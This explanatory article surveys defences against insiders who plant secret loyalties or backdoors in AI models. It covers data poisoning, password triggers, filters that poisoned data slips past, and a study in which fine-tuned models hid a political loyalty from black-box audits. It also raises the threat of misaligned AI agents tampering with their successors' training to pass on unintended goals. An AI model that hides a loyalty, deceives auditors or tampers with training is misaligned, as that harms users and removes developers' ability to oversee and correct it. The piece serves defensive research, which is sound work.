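Banerjee and Aarne are most worried about secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, called its principal, while appearing to work normally. A model with a sophisticated loyalty would look for opportunities to help its principal, rather than wait for a trigger as a simple backdoor does. Banerjee and Aarne thought models in 2026 could not yet do this, but might be able to soon.

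The principal could be the developer's own chief executive, who might want a model that quietly influences policy or public debate. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can override controls, justify unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews meant to catch them. Junior researchers have less authority, but they handle the data and the training software every day. The law may not deter either group much. Where no foreign government is involved, US prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests it against an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.

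The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends that the AI industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

Banerjee and Aarne also count misaligned AI agents, which have goals their developers didn't intend, as a threat with direct internal access. Such an agent might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. It would have plenty of opportunity, since developers already use models to write code and want them to automate AI research.

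*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists what a rogue person or model could corrupt, including synthetic data, training code, evaluations, and the environments and AI graders that developers use for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores its attempts receive, so much of its training data doesn't exist until the run begins. An insider who altered the grader would change what the model learned without touching a stored dataset, so a complete record would have to cover the graders and environments too.

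### Forethought's three plans

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, sorts developers' defences into three plans.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the trained model for hidden goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent anyone from swapping a widely deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
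| Track all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |

According to the note, frontier developers were probably at Plan C in January 2026. An insider at such a company can train a disloyal copy of the model separately and put it into service after the auditors have approved the original, so the insider doesn't need to poison any data.

Under Plan B, the insider has to get the disloyalty into the model that the auditors will examine. A password makes the disloyalty easier to hide, because the model can behave perfectly until somebody enters it. If the password is eight random lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and an auditor trying them one by one would need about 100 billion attempts on average. Forethought's author considers Plan B a temporary measure at best and thinks developers should move to Plan A. With the training data on record, the auditor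 might not have to guess, because in the simpler attacks the password appears in the poisoned examples as plain text.

### Anthropic's goals as of October 2026

Anthropic has since described its progress on all three measures. It already audits its models, partly with interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a model rather than only its answers. To guard against swaps, it has built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from a specific set of weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all text that passes between its internal systems, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. The prototype checks weights, but Forethought's second measure also covers prompts, which an employee at xAI changed without approval.

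Tracking data is still a goal. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027, in which it would keep central records of all its critical development activities and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The public version of the goal doesn't specify whether these records would include every training example or be tamper-proof. Plan A requires both.

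Anthropic also tried reviewing the data directly. *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of retired targets, describes a plan to check a representative sample of the data and rewards used in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The check looked for egregious conflicts, detectable by Claude itself, between this material and Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should behave. It found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later rerun on another sample also flagged nothing.

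These results give some reassurance about careless mistakes, but much less about a deliberate attack. An insider could write examples that look harmless to Claude, and a sample can easily miss a few hundred documents.

### What a complete record adds

Suppose that, a few days before release, the data engineer slips 300 photographs into the mushroom classifier's last round of training. Each shows a death cap with a white pebble beside the stem and is labelled edible. The engineer doesn't enter them in the dataset. The finished classifier recognises death caps unless there is a pebble in the picture.

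Under Plan B, the auditors have only the classifier. They can test it on thousands of death caps without ever trying one next to a white pebble.

Under Plan A, the training program rejects data that aren't in the record, and attestation or replay can show that nobody bypassed this rule. The engineer then has to declare the 300 photographs, which exposes them to inspection. The team can rerun its filters on exactly the data that training will use, so adding photographs after the first filtering no longer helps the engineer.

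The record is also useful after training. If a customer reports that the classifier misclassified a photograph of a death cap with a pebble, an investigator can search for other photographs with pebbles, see who added them and examine everything else that person contributed. Without the record, the investigator might never find out why the classifier was faulty.

Post-training data may benefit most from being recorded. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet it less carefully than web data, because everyone expects outsiders to poison the web but few people expect colleagues to poison training data. They consider it an open problem whether someone who knows the bad behaviour can reliably find the examples that caused it, though they think this is easier than finding every kind of poison.

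### Poisoned data that filters miss

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good a filter would have to be. They start from the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, at about 1,150 tokens each, and assume a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 250,000 to get 250 through. Those documents total about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data.

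The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. It also assumes that the filter never flags a clean document, which Banerjee and Aarne admit is unrealistic. With such a filter, the attack would be easy to notice, because all 249,750 flagged documents would be poisoned. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, the poisoned ones would be mixed in with about 870 million clean ones, and the developer would lose a trillion tokens of good data.

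An insider who can study the filter may not need to plant as many malicious samples. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret and to divide the work, so that nobody outside a small group understands the whole system. They also suggest testing the filter with known malicious samples. If it stops catching them, somebody may have tampered with it.

Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a language model failed to remove poisoned samples even though researchers had told it how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of attack.

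Provenance may be the most useful part of the record when an investigator can't tell which samples are poisoned. The investigator can use it to find all the data that came from one contractor or model, and retrain without that data. But this depends on having some reason to suspect that source, and on the insider not having written the provenance record.

### Audits of narrow secret loyalties

If poisoned data gets past the filters, a developer has to find its effects in the finished model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors could do this using black-box methods, which examine a model's responses but not its internal workings.

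Researchers fine-tuned three Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage users to act on extreme views if doing so would benefit the politician, and to behave normally otherwise. In 200 new conversations that met this condition, each model encouraged the user to act about 70% of the time. This happened at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations that did not meet the condition, and at most 1% of the time with a different politician.

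Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five techniques, including questioning the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it to continue. They collected 30 responses for each technique and model, and repeated the test with different amounts of inside knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
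| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% |

Thirty responses are too few to rule out a detection rate of several per cent for any one technique. But the three rows with 0% cover 1,350 responses across all the techniques and models, with no detections.

An automated auditing agent called Petri did little better. It ran 20 audits of each model at each level of knowledge and couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals until it was told both the politician and the condition. Even then, the loyal models misbehaved in only 40% to 50% of audits, while the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor without the original model for comparison could easily have mistaken a model with no loyalty for a loyal one.

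In a January note, Forethought guessed that black-box audits "could probably catch a secret loyalty" in the models of the time. That may still be true of a loyalty that is always active. But the note also describes loyalties activated by a password as very hard for audits to catch, and the narrow loyalty in these experiments is more like those.

The loyalty was hard to find partly because it often failed to appear in unfamiliar conversations, which would also make it less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger also didn't try white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings. They suggest that simple white-box tests might succeed here, since such tests detected other backdoors in earlier work.

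Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on poisoned conversations diluted with ordinary ones. They then asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how concerning each of 100 random conversations from each mixture was, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
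|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The search found at least one poisoned conversation in every case. When Lamerton and Roger audited the models trained on these mixtures, no technique detected the loyalty in more than about 3% of responses, even when the auditor knew which politician was involved. This is good evidence for Plan A over Plan B, because a developer without a record of its training data would have had nothing to search.

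It doesn't show that the search would work on a full training set. Two ordinary conversations in each sample received the top rating, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, searching a full training set for a few hundred poisoned documents would produce millions of false alarms. The rate is very uncertain, since it comes from so few conversations. The poisoned examples were also unusually easy to spot because they openly encouraged violence and other crimes. Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler ones might escape such a search entirely.

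In the study, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply took fewer than 900 examples to install in the 7-billion-parameter model, while the loyalty needed the full training set of about 60,000 conversations. If more complicated disloyalty generally takes more data, the most dangerous attacks may leave the most evidence in the record.

### Advantages for defenders

An auditor can narrow the search for a secret loyalty because it must benefit somebody, and the number of plausible principals is limited. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each likely principal with each likely activation condition and comparing the results with those for similar people. With 25 principals, 100 conditions and 20 audits for each combination, this would take 50,000 audits, plus the comparisons. They consider a search of even moderate breadth too expensive. A company that spends hundreds of millions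 of dollars on training could perhaps afford these audits, but the 100 conditions might not include the one that activates the loyalty.

The developer can also train the model further after the insider has finished, usually with far more computing power than the insider has. One Forethought proposal is to plant several harmless passwords, train the model to ignore them, and test whether it then ignores the insider's password as well. A developer could also carry out known attacks on copies of its own model and look for the traces they leave. Nobody has yet shown that either approach works reliably on a secret loyalty.

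Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government customers buy models from several developers and have them check one another's work, since an insider at one company is unlikely to control the other companies' models.

Most of these advantages are weaker against an insider who knows the defences, so Forethought's author suggests that developers may need to restrict details of their audits. Such secrecy can lower the quality of the work and gives more power to the few people who know everything, as Banerjee and Aarne concede about filters. Those people would be the insiders best placed to carry out an attack.

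### Storage and productivity costs

Storing the training data is fairly cheap. At about 4 bytes per token, the 100 trillion tokens in Banerjee and Aarne's example would take 400 terabytes as text, though images and video would need much more. The cost rises steeply if the developer also records how the model changed during training. Banerjee and Aarne say that saving the weights, the optimiser's state and other details at every step would probably create major storage bottlenecks. The sketches in Training Witnesses are one attempt to avoid these bottlenecks.

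Write-once storage also makes it hard to delete personal data or copyrighted text when the law requires it. A developer could delete the text and keep its hash. The hash would show that something had been there, but nobody could search the text.

Productivity may be the bigger obstacle. Engineers change datasets constantly, and waiting for approval slows every experiment. Banerjee and Aarne say many of the measures they recommend cause enough friction to prevent companies from adopting them. Anthropic has built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security practices would slow its work. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of that project by more than four months to focus on more immediate security improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

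The Forethought paper is more optimistic about the longer term, predicting that by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, AI systems will probably have sped up engineering enough for developers to track all their training data. But AI agents are among the insiders such a record is meant to guard against, so a developer that lets them build it will need someone else to check their work.
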